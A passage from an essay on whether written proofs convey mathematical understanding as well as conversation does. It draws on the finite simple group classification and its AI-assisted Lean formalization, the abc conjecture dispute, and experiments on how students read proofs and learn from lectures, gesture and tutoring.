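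Most of the people who told this story to Quanta Magazine had worked on the new book or promoted it, so they had some reason to make the old texts sound hopeless. Freedman had no such reason, so his admission that he had probably been careless with the exposition makes the account more credible. The account supports the claim that text conveys less understanding than personal contact, at least for the texts of 1982 and 1990. But it also suggests that writing could have conveyed that understanding, because most of what readers lacked in 1990 was background, intermediate steps and an overview, which twenty people later wrote down. They had Freedman available to lecture, and nobody knows whether they could have done it from the paper alone.

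### The enormous theorem

Every finite group is built from finite simple groups, much as every whole number is a product of primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Each is a cyclic group of prime order (such as the rotations of a regular pentagon), an alternating group (half of all the ways to shuffle a set of objects), a group of Lie type (a finite relative of certain continuous groups), or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

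The classification of finite simple groups can be stated in one sentence, but its proof takes up about 15,000 pages in some 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Remmert and Waldecker (2026) describe in *Big mathematics* how these mathematicians organized the work. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein proposed assuming that the list of simple groups was incomplete and studying the smallest missing group. He divided the possibilities into cases by the group's internal structure, and told his colleagues which cases were done, which were open and where he expected trouble. A young mathematician could contribute by working on one case without mastering the rest. By 1976 many in the field felt the work was nearly over.

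The community split an enormous problem into parts that different people could check. But Gorenstein could propose the division only after decades of work on the subject, and he spent years assigning tasks and tracking progress. Remmert and Waldecker think that someone else might have taken this role, but that the proof needed at least one person with the whole picture in mind.

The people working on the cases also met constantly. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, found that their techniques spread mostly through personal, often informal communication, and that the printed proofs served as a kind of shorthand for arguments already settled in person. For example, John Thompson lectured at Oberwolfach in Germany in 1960 on an early stage of his work with Walter Feit on groups of odd order, long before they published it. The US Air Force paid $133,500 for a year of group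 theory at Princeton in 1968–69, about $1.3 million in 2025 prices.

Mathematicians in the Soviet Union published many relevant papers in the same period. Remmert and Waldecker were surprised to find hardly any sign that either side referred to the other's work. This is roughly what one would expect if papers spread poorly without personal contact, but language and the difficulty of obtaining journals may also explain it. The literature review is still preliminary.

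Mathematicians in close contact can also come to trust a result before it is fully proved. Gorenstein declared the classification of finite simple groups complete in 1981, but one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on a partial, unpublished treatment. Until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages, outsiders who cited the theorem were relying on an incomplete proof.

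By then the community was ageing. Scientific American reported in 2015 that Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, then between 66 and 71, might be the only people alive who understood the proof. Solomon doubted that anyone had read all of it. Steingart calls the danger "uninvention", meaning that the papers would remain in libraries but nobody would know how to find them or fit them together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, argue that any account of how mathematicians know the theorem has to be social. They point out that Easwaran's standard describes a single expert considering each step, which is hard to apply to a proof that no single expert has worked through.

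Gorenstein had seen the problem early, and in 1982 he and Lyons recruited Solomon to write a "second-generation" proof, reorganized and cut to 3,000 or 4,000 pages. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death. *Update on GLS* (Lyons and Solomon, 2019) listed eight published volumes and at least three in progress. In 2025 Lyons and Solomon, then about 80 and 76, were still publishing new arguments for the proof, such as *A Reduction Theorem for Simple Groups with e(G) = 3*.

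Few younger mathematicians joined them. Many saw the classification as finished and wanted to prove something new, much as Jaffe and Quinn had predicted for areas where others have already received the credit. One who did join, Inna Capdeboscq, had taken a class from Solomon, who later asked her to help with some missing pieces. She then did the exercises and helped write the text, so we can't tell from her case whether she learned most from Solomon, the exercises or the writing.

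### A computer-checked classification

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete formal proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code, or nearly 2,900 for every page of the original proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formalization follows the first-generation proof. They gave the agents a blueprint drawn from 139 papers and books.

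Most of the errors this exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and conditions that authors had forgotten to state. There were also 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. A group at Tsinghua University had met the same sort of problem in an earlier project, FormaTheoria, which by August 2026 had formalized four theorems that the classification depends on. The journalist Han Yangmei reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) that authors had omitted conditions they had given earlier, or had expected readers to recognize that two definitions were equivalent. The Tsinghua group also found two standard works whose definitions conflicted. Experts had presumably read past such problems for decades, as they read past the misprint in Thurston's definition of the derivative.

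The most serious problem concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definitions it needs:

- O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is a group inside G, and it is normal if relabelling it by the symmetries in G leaves it unchanged as a whole.)
- An involution is an element t that is not the identity but gives the identity when done twice.
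- The centralizer C(t) consists of the elements that commute with t, so that doing them before or after t makes no difference.
- G is unbalanced if, for some involution t, O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

For example, let G be the alternating group on seven cards, which contains every shuffle made with an even number of swaps. Let t swap cards 1 and 2 and also cards 3 and 4. Of the 24 shuffles in G that commute with t, the three that only rotate cards 5, 6 and 7 form O(C(t)). But G is simple, so its only normal subgroups are G itself, with 2,520 elements, and the identity alone. O(G) therefore contains just the identity, and G is unbalanced.

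The theorem classifies groups of this kind, and John Walter published a proof of it in 1986. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the proof depends on. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it by another route. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that one counterexample is PSL₂(49), a group with only 58,800 elements. Anyone who asked whether Walter's assertion held for that group could in principle have found the error at any time in forty years, but somebody had to suspect that the question was worth asking.

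Huxiu also reports that Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon on the repair and based it on Solomon's work from 1976. *FormaTheoria* (2026) thanks the same two men for valuable discussions. Both projects, then, worked from the literature with help from people who had spent their careers on it.

The formalization also raises the question of who understands its content. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard notes that the formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom could prove the theorem from them.

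One fear behind the second-generation project was that mathematicians would have to rely on four elderly experts to assure them that the classification is true. The formal proof largely removes that fear. The other fear was that nobody would know why the list of groups ends where it does, and 43 million lines of code can't do much about that by themselves. A student who wants to understand why would probably still start with the volumes by Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon.

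Members of the old community tolerated local errors, skipped details and trusted each other, and they still arrived at a correct theorem. This supports Thurston's confidence in human checking, although the quasithin case shows that they sometimes declared a proof complete well before it was.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor, where a + b = c. Multiplying the different primes that divide a, b or c gives a number r, which is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, r is 2 · 3 · 5 · 11 = 330. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, r is only 2 · 3 · 5 = 30. The conjecture limits how extreme such exceptions can be. It states that for any exponent k greater than 1, only finitely many triples satisfy c > rᵏ.

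In August 2012 Mochizuki, a number theorist in Kyoto, released four papers, about 500 pages long in total, claiming a proof of the abc conjecture. They rest on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had developed himself and almost nobody else knew. According to *easy as abc* (2022), mathematicians held workshops on the papers in 2015 and 2016, but the presentations did not persuade the field.

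In March 2018 two number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. *Why abc is still a conjecture*, by Scholze and Stix, describes the discussions as intense and constructive. They concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy. Mochizuki and Hoshi disagreed that the problem Scholze and Stix raised was a gap.

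The dispute centred on a single step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki works there with several copies of the same mathematical objects and insists on keeping them distinct. Scholze and Stix argued that one may identify the copies, and that the inequality he needs then no longer follows. He replied that identifying them discards the point of the theory. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)* (2018) he also complained that they had offered vague doubts but no rigorous proofs, or even sketches of proofs, of their negative claims.

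In 2020 a journal published by Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers while he was its chief editor, and it printed them in 2021. Peter Woit, who has followed the affair on his blog, wrote in *Latest on abc* that it was unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. Scholze said his judgement had not changed. In a later post, *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit described the remaining defenders as a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Woit is plainly on one side of the argument, but the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island also reported in September 2025 that mainstream mathematicians still considered the conjecture unproven.

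Kirti Joshi rejects both positions in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). He calls every assertion in the Scholze–Stix critique mathematically false, finds Mochizuki's proof incomplete, and offers his own work as a sound version of the theory. In an earlier report, he wrote that people had widely accepted the critique because neither Mochizuki nor the experts around him could give satisfactory answers or examples.

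The five days of conversation in Kyoto did not produce agreement. They show personal contact failing to transmit understanding, as some people claim, only if the argument is right. In that case, talking did not make up for the missing background, even between willing experts. If the argument is wrong, as most number theorists think, the conversation did what it should, because the visitors left with a definite objection to one step.

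The affair also fits poorly with Tatton-Brown's view that adding detail resolves doubts. Scholze and Stix had narrowed their doubts to one corollary and could question its author at length. But the two sides could not agree on what would count as an answer, because each thought the other had misdescribed the objects involved. A formal proof would avoid this problem by requiring someone to define those objects before the argument began.

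### What three famous cases can establish

| Case | Text available | Contact available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc embedding theorem | An outline in 1982, a difficult book in 1990 and a full account in 2021 | A few experts at first, then lectures to 50 younger mathematicians in 2013 | Experts accepted it; understanding faded, then recovered |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 15,000 scattered pages, a partial rewriting and a formal proof in 2026 | Very close for decades, then shrinking as members aged | Correct theorem; few people understand the whole proof |
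| abc conjecture | Some 500 pages, in print since 2021 | Workshops and a week of discussion in Kyoto | No agreement; most mathematicians reject the proof |

Historians and journalists wrote about these cases because they are dramatic. They rarely write about a clear paper that strangers read, understood and extended without meeting its author, although this may happen every week. Famous cases in which understanding was nearly lost are therefore weak evidence of how often written mathematics fails to convey it.

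There is no comparison group either. Measuring how much the 1982 paper held back topology would require a second community that had received the 2021 book forty years earlier. The recovery after 2013 is the closest substitute, but the organizers supplied lectures, a better text and fresh enthusiasm together, so their effects are hard to separate. Incentives also changed, since writing a book with colleagues brings a kind of credit that working alone to fill the gaps in Freedman's paper did not.

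All three arguments are also exceptionally hard. The best topologists called one of the proofs incomprehensible after two evenings of lectures, and it would have been difficult to learn from any text. That difficulty may explain both why so few people learned it from the page and why those who learned it needed so much conversation.

### Watching ordinary seminars and referees

Sociologists who watch mathematicians at routine work avoid the bias towards famous cases. In *Chalk* (2014), Michael Barany and Donald MacKenzie drew on interviews with university mathematicians and observation of their research seminar, studying what people did with blackboards and paper as well as what they said. Writing on a board is slow, everyone can see it, and the speaker can erase it. Much of it makes little sense without the accompanying speech and gestures, so a photograph of the board taken afterwards would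 capture only part of the explanation.

In *The materiality of mathematics* (2014), Christian Greiffenhagen analysed video recordings of lectures in formal logic. The lecturers used lines and boxes, reserved areas of the board for particular purposes, and arranged the writing to show the proof's overall structure. This could help show what the line-by-line proof about primes concealed. A lecturer can write the goal at the bottom of the board first, work out what would be enough to reach it, and fill in the space above.

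Both studies show that mathematicians explain proofs with resources that papers seldom contain, which makes Thurston's account of gesture and drawing more credible. However, an author can draw boxes on a page too. Neither study tested what the audience learned, so experiments are needed to find out whether these resources help listeners understand more.

Greiffenhagen's later study of refereeing drew on more than 100 referee reports and other correspondence, and on his interviews with editors. The editors valued peer review for adding some certainty that a paper is correct, but they did not think it guarantees this. He also found that referees and authors sometimes disagree about whether an argument is a proof, usually because one of them sees a substantial gap where the other sees a routine step. Edwards's hurried approval of Freedman's paper and the quarrel over Corollary 3.12 are extreme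 examples of difficulties that are common in refereeing.

According to the editors, publication is often only the first stage of a result's acceptance, which comes as other mathematicians use it over the years. Use is a reasonable test of whether a theorem is true, because a false one is likely to cause contradictions eventually, but it is a poor test of whether anyone understands the proof. For example, topologists relied on the disc embedding theorem for three decades, though most of them could not have explained why the discs exist.

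## Experiments on students and experts reading proofs and hearing lectures

Researchers in mathematics education have tested what people, mostly undergraduates, learn from written proofs and lectures. Alcock, Hodds and colleagues point out in *Investigating and improving undergraduate proof comprehension* (2015) that undergraduates have to learn much of their subject from written proofs.

### What to ask a reader

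In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (2012), Mejía-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues proposed seven kinds of question to test whether someone understands a proof. Three are about particular lines: what the terms mean, why a claim follows, and which lines depend on which. The other four are about the whole proof: its main ideas, its division into parts, whether its method works elsewhere, and how it applies to an example.

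They illustrated the questions with a proof that infinitely many primes are three more than a multiple of 4, which is closely related to the argument that produced the number 923. In the proof, "triadic" means three more than a multiple of 4, and "monadic" means one more. The first step shows that a product of monadic numbers is monadic. If 3, p₂, …, pₙ were the only triadic primes, then M = 4p₂⋯pₙ + 3 would have only monadic prime factors and so would be monadic, which is a contradiction because M is triadic.

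Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, turned this into a test with 14 questions, two of each kind. One line-level question asks why 3 can't divide M, given that it doesn't divide 4p₂⋯pₙ. The answer is that if 3 divided M, it would also divide M − 3, which equals 4p₂⋯pₙ. A whole-proof question asks why the proof includes the step showing that a product of monadic numbers is monadic. A student could confirm that this first step is true and still not know why it is there, because the proof doesn't use it until the end.

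In another question, students must say what M should be in a proof about primes of the form 6k + 5. The answer is 6p₂⋯pₙ + 5, with 5 as the first prime on the list, but a student can get this by changing every 4 to a 6 and every 3 to a 5. To address this, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues suggested asking students to justify the choice, or showing them a bad choice and asking what goes wrong. A question about primes of the form 8k + 7 would catch students who only substitute. The same method gives M = 8p₂⋯pₙ + 7, and if 7 is the only prime on the list, M is 15. Its prime factors are 3 and 5, and neither has the right form. A student who knows the purpose of the proof's first step can predict this failure, since numbers that are not of the form 8k + 7 can have a product that is.

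The published version of this otherwise careful test contains an error. The summary scored as correct begins by saying that the proof assumes there are infinitely many triadic primes, when it assumes there are finitely many. A student who read the summary literally would have had reason to reject it.

When Hodds and colleagues analysed the scores of 76 students, they found only one underlying factor. Students who did well on the line-level questions tended to do well on the others too, which suggests that checking a proof and understanding it are related. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, reached a similar conclusion about early undergraduate mathematics by having judges compare pairs of students' written answers and choose the better one.

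This is weak evidence against a sharp division between the two. Two abilities can be correlated across a group of students and still be different, as height and weight are. The test was also fairly rough, since Hodds and colleagues estimated that about 45 per cent of the variation in scores came from knowledge and skills other than comprehension of the proof. The seven kinds of question also leave out two things that mathematicians had mentioned: recognizing where a proof stops being routine, and recognizing why the obvious approach fails. Those sound closer to what Thurston meant by understanding than knowing the meaning of "triadic" does.

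Many students would not see the point of the whole-proof questions. The American Mathematical Society's *Mathematics Professors and Mathematics Majors’ Expectations of Lectures in Advanced Mathematics* (2015) reports a survey in which 75 per cent of mathematics majors believed they understood a proof completely if they understood how each step followed from previous work. Their professors hope they will also learn techniques and new ways of thinking about a concept.

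We also can't assume that these students are good at checking proofs. Annie Selden recalls an early study in a chapter of Weber and Savić's *New Directions for Mathematics Education Research on Proving* (2025). She and John Selden gave eight students in a first course on proof four arguments for one theorem about whole numbers, all written by other students. The eight students did no better than chance at telling which arguments were correct. This subject starts from the complaint of people who verified every line of a proof and understood nothing. Those people can verify a line, but a confused undergraduate may have neither verified the proof nor understood it.

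### A good lecture and what six students took from it

In *Lectures in advanced mathematics*, Lew, Fukawa-Connelly and colleagues filmed a professor they call Dr. A, who had taught for over thirty years and whose colleagues and students thought him outstanding. They chose him because a bad lecturer's students might fail to understand simply because the teaching was poor. They studied ten minutes of a real analysis course, in which he proved that if 0 < r < 1 and |xₙ − xₙ₋₁| < rⁿ for any two consecutive terms of a sequence, then the sequence converges.

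The obvious way to prove that a sequence converges is to name its limit and show that the terms approach it. Here nobody can name the limit, because the theorem doesn't say what the terms are. But a Cauchy sequence, one whose terms eventually all lie as close to each other as one likes, always converges. So it is enough to take two terms, with m later than n, and bound the distance between them:

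|xₘ − xₙ| ≤ |xₙ₊₁ − xₙ| + … + |xₘ − xₘ₋₁|

< rⁿ⁺¹ + … + rᵐ

< rⁿ⁺¹/(1 − r)

The first line uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than one with stops. The last uses the formula for a geometric series. Since r is less than 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. When r is ½, for example, every term after the tenth lies within 1/1024 of the tenth.

Dr. A watched the film and stopped it wherever he had been trying to convey an idea. He named five ideas:

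- The terms of a Cauchy sequence "bunch up".
- If one doesn't know the limit, one can show that the sequence is Cauchy instead.
- Proofs that a sequence is Cauchy have a standard layout.
- The triangle inequality helps to keep a sum small.
- So does the geometric series, which belongs in every student's toolbox.

The researchers had independently noticed all but the first and thought he had expressed them clearly. Another instructor who watched the film picked out three of the five.

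Two weeks after the lecture, Lew and colleagues interviewed six volunteers from the class in pairs. Dr. A rated one of them below average and the rest average or better. With three pairs and five ideas, there were 15 chances for a pair to name an idea. Working from their notes, the pairs named none. They then watched the whole proof again on video, with a copy of the board work and knowing that questions would follow, and named two. When the interviewer played them only the short clips where Dr. A made his points, they named six more. Asked directly whether they had got a particular idea from the proof, they recognized another three. They missed the remaining four, including the geometric series, which no pair described as a way of keeping something small.

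The second idea is the most telling because two of the pairs could follow it but had not realized that it was the point. Dr. A had said three times that the limit was unknown and that this was the reason to look for a Cauchy sequence, and both pairs restated this easily when they saw the clips.

One reason is that he wrote a polished proof on the board but explained aloud how to find such a proof, so four of his five ideas never appeared in writing. Four of the students had copied the board almost word for word, one had taken no notes, and only one had written down anything he said. Lew and colleagues cite estimates that lecturers speak 100 to 125 words a minute while students write about 20, so students have to choose what to record, and they naturally copy the board.

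Another reason is vocabulary. Dr. A said "small" eight times, meaning that a quantity can be made as close to zero as one likes. One student thought it meant that an expression was not too complicated, and suggested using a computer algebra system to simplify it. The researchers and the other instructor found the word clear.

Six volunteers and ten minutes of one course can't show how often this happens. Dr. A also said that he normally draws many more diagrams, and the students learned something, though mostly about manipulating expressions. But a larger study supports the finding about the board. In *Informal Content and Student Note-Taking in Advanced Mathematics Classes*, Fukawa-Connelly, Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2017) looked in lectures for informal content, meaning ways of thinking that formal symbolic statements don't capture. They found an average of 32 instances per lecture, so the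 common complaint that lecturers recite only definitions, theorems and proofs is unfair. But lecturers presented most of this content orally, and students typically recorded what they saw in writing.

These studies fit poorly with the claim that text conveys less understanding than personal contact. Dr. A was in the room, gesturing and asking his students questions, but their notes recorded only the text. If he had written "limit unknown, so show it is Cauchy" on the board, most of them would probably have copied it, though they might not have known how to use it. A lecture is also a poor example of personal contact. Thurston himself thought that lecturers go through the motions of saying what students ought to learn while the students are still struggling with the language.

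### Getting more from the same page

In 2012, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock used eye-tracking to compare how undergraduates and mathematicians read short arguments. According to Hodds and colleagues, the students gave more of their attention to the algebra and less to the surrounding words, where authors usually state the logic. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines significantly more often, which is consistent with looking for connections between them.

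Many mathematicians say that they skim a proof for its main idea before reading it closely, much as Thurston described looking over several paragraphs of formulas. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of this in their eye-movement recordings. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who had interviewed mathematicians about their reading, disputed the conclusion. The task may explain some of the disagreement, since someone judging whether a few lines are valid has less reason to skim than someone deciding whether to spend a week on a long paper. Eye movements are also hard to interpret. A reader fixes on more than a hundred spots a minute, and Inglis and Alcock themselves warned against reading meaning into any single one.

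If students read badly because they don't look for connections, telling them to look might help. Hodds and colleagues tried this with self-explanation training. They used a few slides to teach readers to pick out the key idea in each line and explain the line using earlier lines or things they already knew. They also distinguished explaining a line from restating it. A reader who responds to the claim that 2(k + l + p) is even with "OK, I understand that" hasn't explained it. A better response is that k + l + p is a whole number because k, l and p are, and that twice a whole number is even.

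In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates worked through the slides for about twenty minutes, without feedback, while another 38 read about the history of right-angled triangles. Both groups then studied the proof about triadic primes, commented aloud on each line, and took the 28-point test with the proof in front of them. The trained students averaged 18.2 and the others 14.2, a difference of almost one standard deviation. This difference was larger than the one between third-year and first-year students, who averaged 17.8 and 14.9. The trained students also gave about twice as many real explanations (11.5 against 5.8) and facts that the proof had left unstated.

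The second experiment recorded eye movements, with usable data from 28 students. Trained readers scored 7.56 out of 10 on a multiple-choice test, and untrained readers 5.56. The trained group did not spend significantly longer reading, but their eyes rested longer on each spot and moved between lines more often, as the mathematicians' eyes had. The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures, where 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes on a booklet about either self-explanation or time management. The benefit was much smaller, about 0.41 standard deviations, and was still 0.35 twenty days later, when the students read a different proof.

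So the training helped readers get more out of a proof without any change to its wording. Readers could have supplied part of what a text seems to leave out, but didn't. The training was itself a text. It contained no facts about the proofs in the test, and no teacher explained it, yet students learned from it a habit that people might have expected them to pick up only by watching a mathematician at work.

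But the experiments are weaker evidence about reading research papers. Hodds and colleagues chose the proof about triadic primes because it needs only prime numbers, divisibility and routine algebra, which every participant already knew. The topologists who couldn't follow Freedman's outline in 1981 knew to ask why one line follows from another, but they lacked background, and self-explanation can't supply a theorem the reader has never heard of. Even the trained students, who had the background they needed, missed about a third of the marks.

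Prompting readers to explain doesn't always help, either. Hodds and colleagues mention a study in which children who had received good conceptual teaching gained nothing more from prompts to explain it to themselves. Weber and Savić say it is still an open question which prompts work and why. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues compared different prompts by dividing 92 people learning calculus into three groups. One group gave no explanations, another chose explanations from a menu, and the third wrote their own and received feedback on them from a language model. All three groups learned, and writing explanations with feedback improved the quality of the explanations people gave on unfamiliar problems. The learners were solving problems rather than reading proofs, though, and the feedback means the experiment partly tested tutoring.

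### Rewriting the proof

Teachers have more often tried to improve the text. In 1983 the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels, with the main idea at the top and the details below. The proof about triadic primes might begin with "We build a triadic number that no triadic prime divides, and show that no such number can exist." The next level would contain the construction, and divisibility by 2 and 3 would come up only at the lowest level. This gives readers much of the plan that Hamami and Morris think they lack when a proof puzzles them.

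Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) found that students who read a structured proof were better at picking out a good summary of it than students who read an ordinary version. They did somewhat worse at justifying steps, applying the method elsewhere and working with examples, though Hodds and colleagues note that these losses were not statistically significant in the first report of this research. Many students complained that the text "jumped around". A structured proof is arranged in levels, which separates some claims from the reasons for them, so a reader has to put them back together.

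If the losses are real, how well students understand a whole proof can differ from how well they understand its lines, even though students who are good at one are usually good at the other. The result also suggests that students can recognize a plan without being able to use it. Hamami and Morris could accept this, since they require readers to work out the author's decisions for themselves, whereas a structured proof states them.

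Another approach is to add the lecturer's voice to the written proof. Alcock and a colleague designed "e-Proofs", slides that each show the whole proof while boxes and arrows pick out the relevant parts and a recording explains them. Students can replay any of it, so Dr. A's students could have heard his main point as often as they liked. This supplies much of what Thurston thought paper lacked. But when Roy, Alcock and Inglis compared e-Proofs with the plain text in 2010, giving students the same time with each, those who had used the e-Proof retained less. The researchers suggested that, because of the commentary, students didn't have to explain the proof to themselves.

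That explanation fits the training experiments, but it is a guess about why the e-Proofs failed, and these particular commentaries may just have been unhelpful. Their failure still casts doubt on the idea that papers fail to convey understanding mainly because they lack commentary. But a recording can't adapt to where a student is stuck, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

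A third suggestion, from Tim Rowland, is to work through the argument on one well-chosen example and let the reader see that it doesn't depend on the choice. A generic version of Euclid's proof might use only the primes 2, 3 and 5 and the number 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31. Rowland found that some trainee teachers saw the general argument in such an example, but others did not, and some generalized too readily. That is a danger here because 31 is prime, so a reader could wrongly conclude that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a prime.

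The most encouraging results come from a much smaller change. The psychologist Richard Catrambone studied people learning to solve problems from worked examples. In one, a judge counts the briefcases that 219 lawyers own: 180 lawyers have one, 17 have two, 13 have three and 9 have four. To estimate the chance that a lawyer owns exactly two, the solution first needs the average:

(1·180 + 2·17 + 3·13 + 4·9)/219 = 289/219 = 1.32

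Learners tend to memorize this as a recipe of multiplying, adding and dividing. They then get stuck when a problem gives the total directly, such as 71 commercials by 20 celebrities, because there is nothing to multiply. They have not noticed that the top of the fraction was a total.

In *Effects of Background on Subgoal Learning*, Catrambone gave 150 students one of three versions of such examples. One version labelled the top of the fraction as the total number of briefcases owned, one labelled it with a bare symbol, and one had no label. Half of each group had taken college mathematics beyond introductory calculus, and the other half had taken no college calculus. On problems that needed the total in a new way, the students with more mathematics did equally well with either label, and better than similar students who saw no label. The students with less mathematics benefited only from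 the label in words.

Surprisingly, even a meaningless symbol helped some readers. Catrambone's explanation is that a label shows that certain steps belong together, and a reader with enough background then works out what they are for. The less experienced readers needed someone to tell them. The evidence for this difference between the two kinds of reader is fairly weak (p = 0.047), but if it is right, the same label conveys more to one reader than to another, and an expert author can easily misjudge how many labels to add. In the algebraic proof about sums of two squares, the term 2abcd is a natural candidate for a label such as "terms that merge four squares into two".

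These were worked examples rather than proofs, and labels don't help equally everywhere. In *Varying effects of subgoal labeled expository text in programming, chemistry, and statistics*, Margulieux, Catrambone and Schaeffer (2018) found that labels in worked examples improved problem solving in all three subjects. Labels in the general explanation accompanying the examples helped in chemistry, helped in programming only when the examples were also labeled, and made no difference in statistics. They think labels in an explanation are useful only when the material is complicated and the tools are unfamiliar. Proofs at the edge of research are complicated and use unfamiliar tools, but the people tested were beginners.

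### Feeling that one understands

All of this work measures what readers can do, whereas mathematicians describing understanding usually report what it felt like. In *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*, Inglis (2026) describes a study that compared the two. He and George Kinnear asked second-year mathematics students to read Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number between 0 and 1. Given any list of decimals, Cantor constructs a number that differs from the first in its first decimal place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list.

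The students rated how well adjectives such as "striking" and "profound" described the proof, and how well they thought they had understood it. They also took a comprehension test and wrote a summary, which experts judged. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota had argued that people who call a proof beautiful are really saying that they understand it. In this study, students who felt that they understood the proof tended to find it more beautiful, but those who did better on the test or the summary did not. Scores on the test and the summary were consistent with each other and with the students' other results, so both measures were probably sound.

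Experienced mathematicians may judge their own understanding better than second-year students do, but the finding is still a reason for caution about what people report after a conversation. A good explanation at a blackboard is enjoyable and may leave the listener with a strong sense of having understood. Thurston's estimate that colleagues can explain a proof to each other in minutes depends on how much they seemed to understand afterwards. To measure their actual understanding, a researcher would have to ask them to use the proof on a new problem and compare their results with those of colleagues who had spent the same time reading.

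## Experiments comparing conversation with reading

Nobody seems to have compared conversation with reading among research mathematicians, but psychologists have run similar experiments on children and undergraduates. Thurston thought that people explain mathematics faster in private conversation because they gesture, draw and respond to one another. Authors can print drawings, so only gesture and response seem to need another person. Researchers have tested these two separately.

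### Gesture

When children see 4 + 6 + 3 = __ + 3, many write 13 instead of 10 because they read the equals sign as an instruction to add the numbers before it. A teacher can say that the two sides have to be equal, and can also sweep one hand under the left side of the equation and the other under the right.

Cook, Duffy and Fenn (2013), in *Consolidation and Transfer of Learning After Observing Hand Gesture*, tested whether seeing a teacher gesture helps children learn. They showed 184 children aged 7 to 10 a video lesson on equations of this kind. All the children heard the same explanation, but only some saw the teacher gesture. On a test straight afterwards, those children got about 42 per cent of the problems right, compared with 31 per cent for the others. A day later the figures were 46 and 30 per cent. On problems of a different type they were 35 and 22 per cent. The percentages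 are approximate because Memory Key read them off a graph for *More evidence of the value of gesture in teaching math*.

Gestures therefore conveyed something that the words alone did not, and the benefit lasted at least overnight. But the children only watched a recording of the teacher. The comparison was also with speech alone, so a printed page with the two sides of the equation underlined might have worked just as well.

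Making gestures may also help more than watching them. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics* describes an earlier experiment in which children who copied the hand movements while practising did better than children who did not. *Hand Gestures and How They Help Children Learn* reports a review of 38 studies, in which gestures helped more when they showed a physical action, such as throwing a ball, than when they stood for something abstract. A topologist might use either kind, tracing how a surface folds or gesturing loosely at the general case.

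### Tutors and texts with the same content

Researchers usually report comparisons like these as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. For example, if students who read a text average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and students with a tutor average 68, the effect size is 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored student did better than about 79 per cent of the readers.

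Students may learn more from a tutor than from a book only because the tutor covers more material. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007), in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading*, tried to rule this out in seven experiments, using physics problems that called for explanations in words. In one problem, a light car and a massive truck collide head-on, and students have to say which vehicle feels the greater force and which one's motion changes more. (The forces are equal, but the car's motion changes more because it has less mass.) In the main comparisons, students wrote an answer and then either discussed it with a tutor (a physicist or a computer program) or read short lessons and revised the answer alone. The researchers wrote the lessons by turning one program's questions into statements. For example, where the program asked which way gravity pulls a pumpkin, the lesson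 stated that it pulls downwards.

In the first experiment, 86 students who had already studied college physics completed the training. They improved by about the same amount whether they worked with a physicist, worked with a program or read the lessons. The readers took about an hour, while students with a human tutor took two, not counting time spent waiting for the tutor to type. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the human tutors to do best.

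The fourth experiment used the same materials with students who had never taken college physics. After a ten-page introduction, 20 of them read the lessons, 20 typed messages to a tutor, and 14 talked to the same tutor. Their average scores on the final multiple-choice test, adjusted for what they knew at the start, were 57, 66 and 74 per cent respectively. Compared with reading, typed tutoring had an effect size of 0.80 and spoken tutoring 1.64, so the average student who talked to the tutor did better than roughly 95 per cent of the readers. A partition kept the tutor and student from seeing each other, so gesture can't explain this result.

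Extra time might explain some of the advantage of talking to the tutor. Students who did so averaged 167 minutes, and the readers averaged 85. VanLehn and colleagues discount this difference because it was not statistically significant, but in groups this small even a real near doubling could fail to reach significance.

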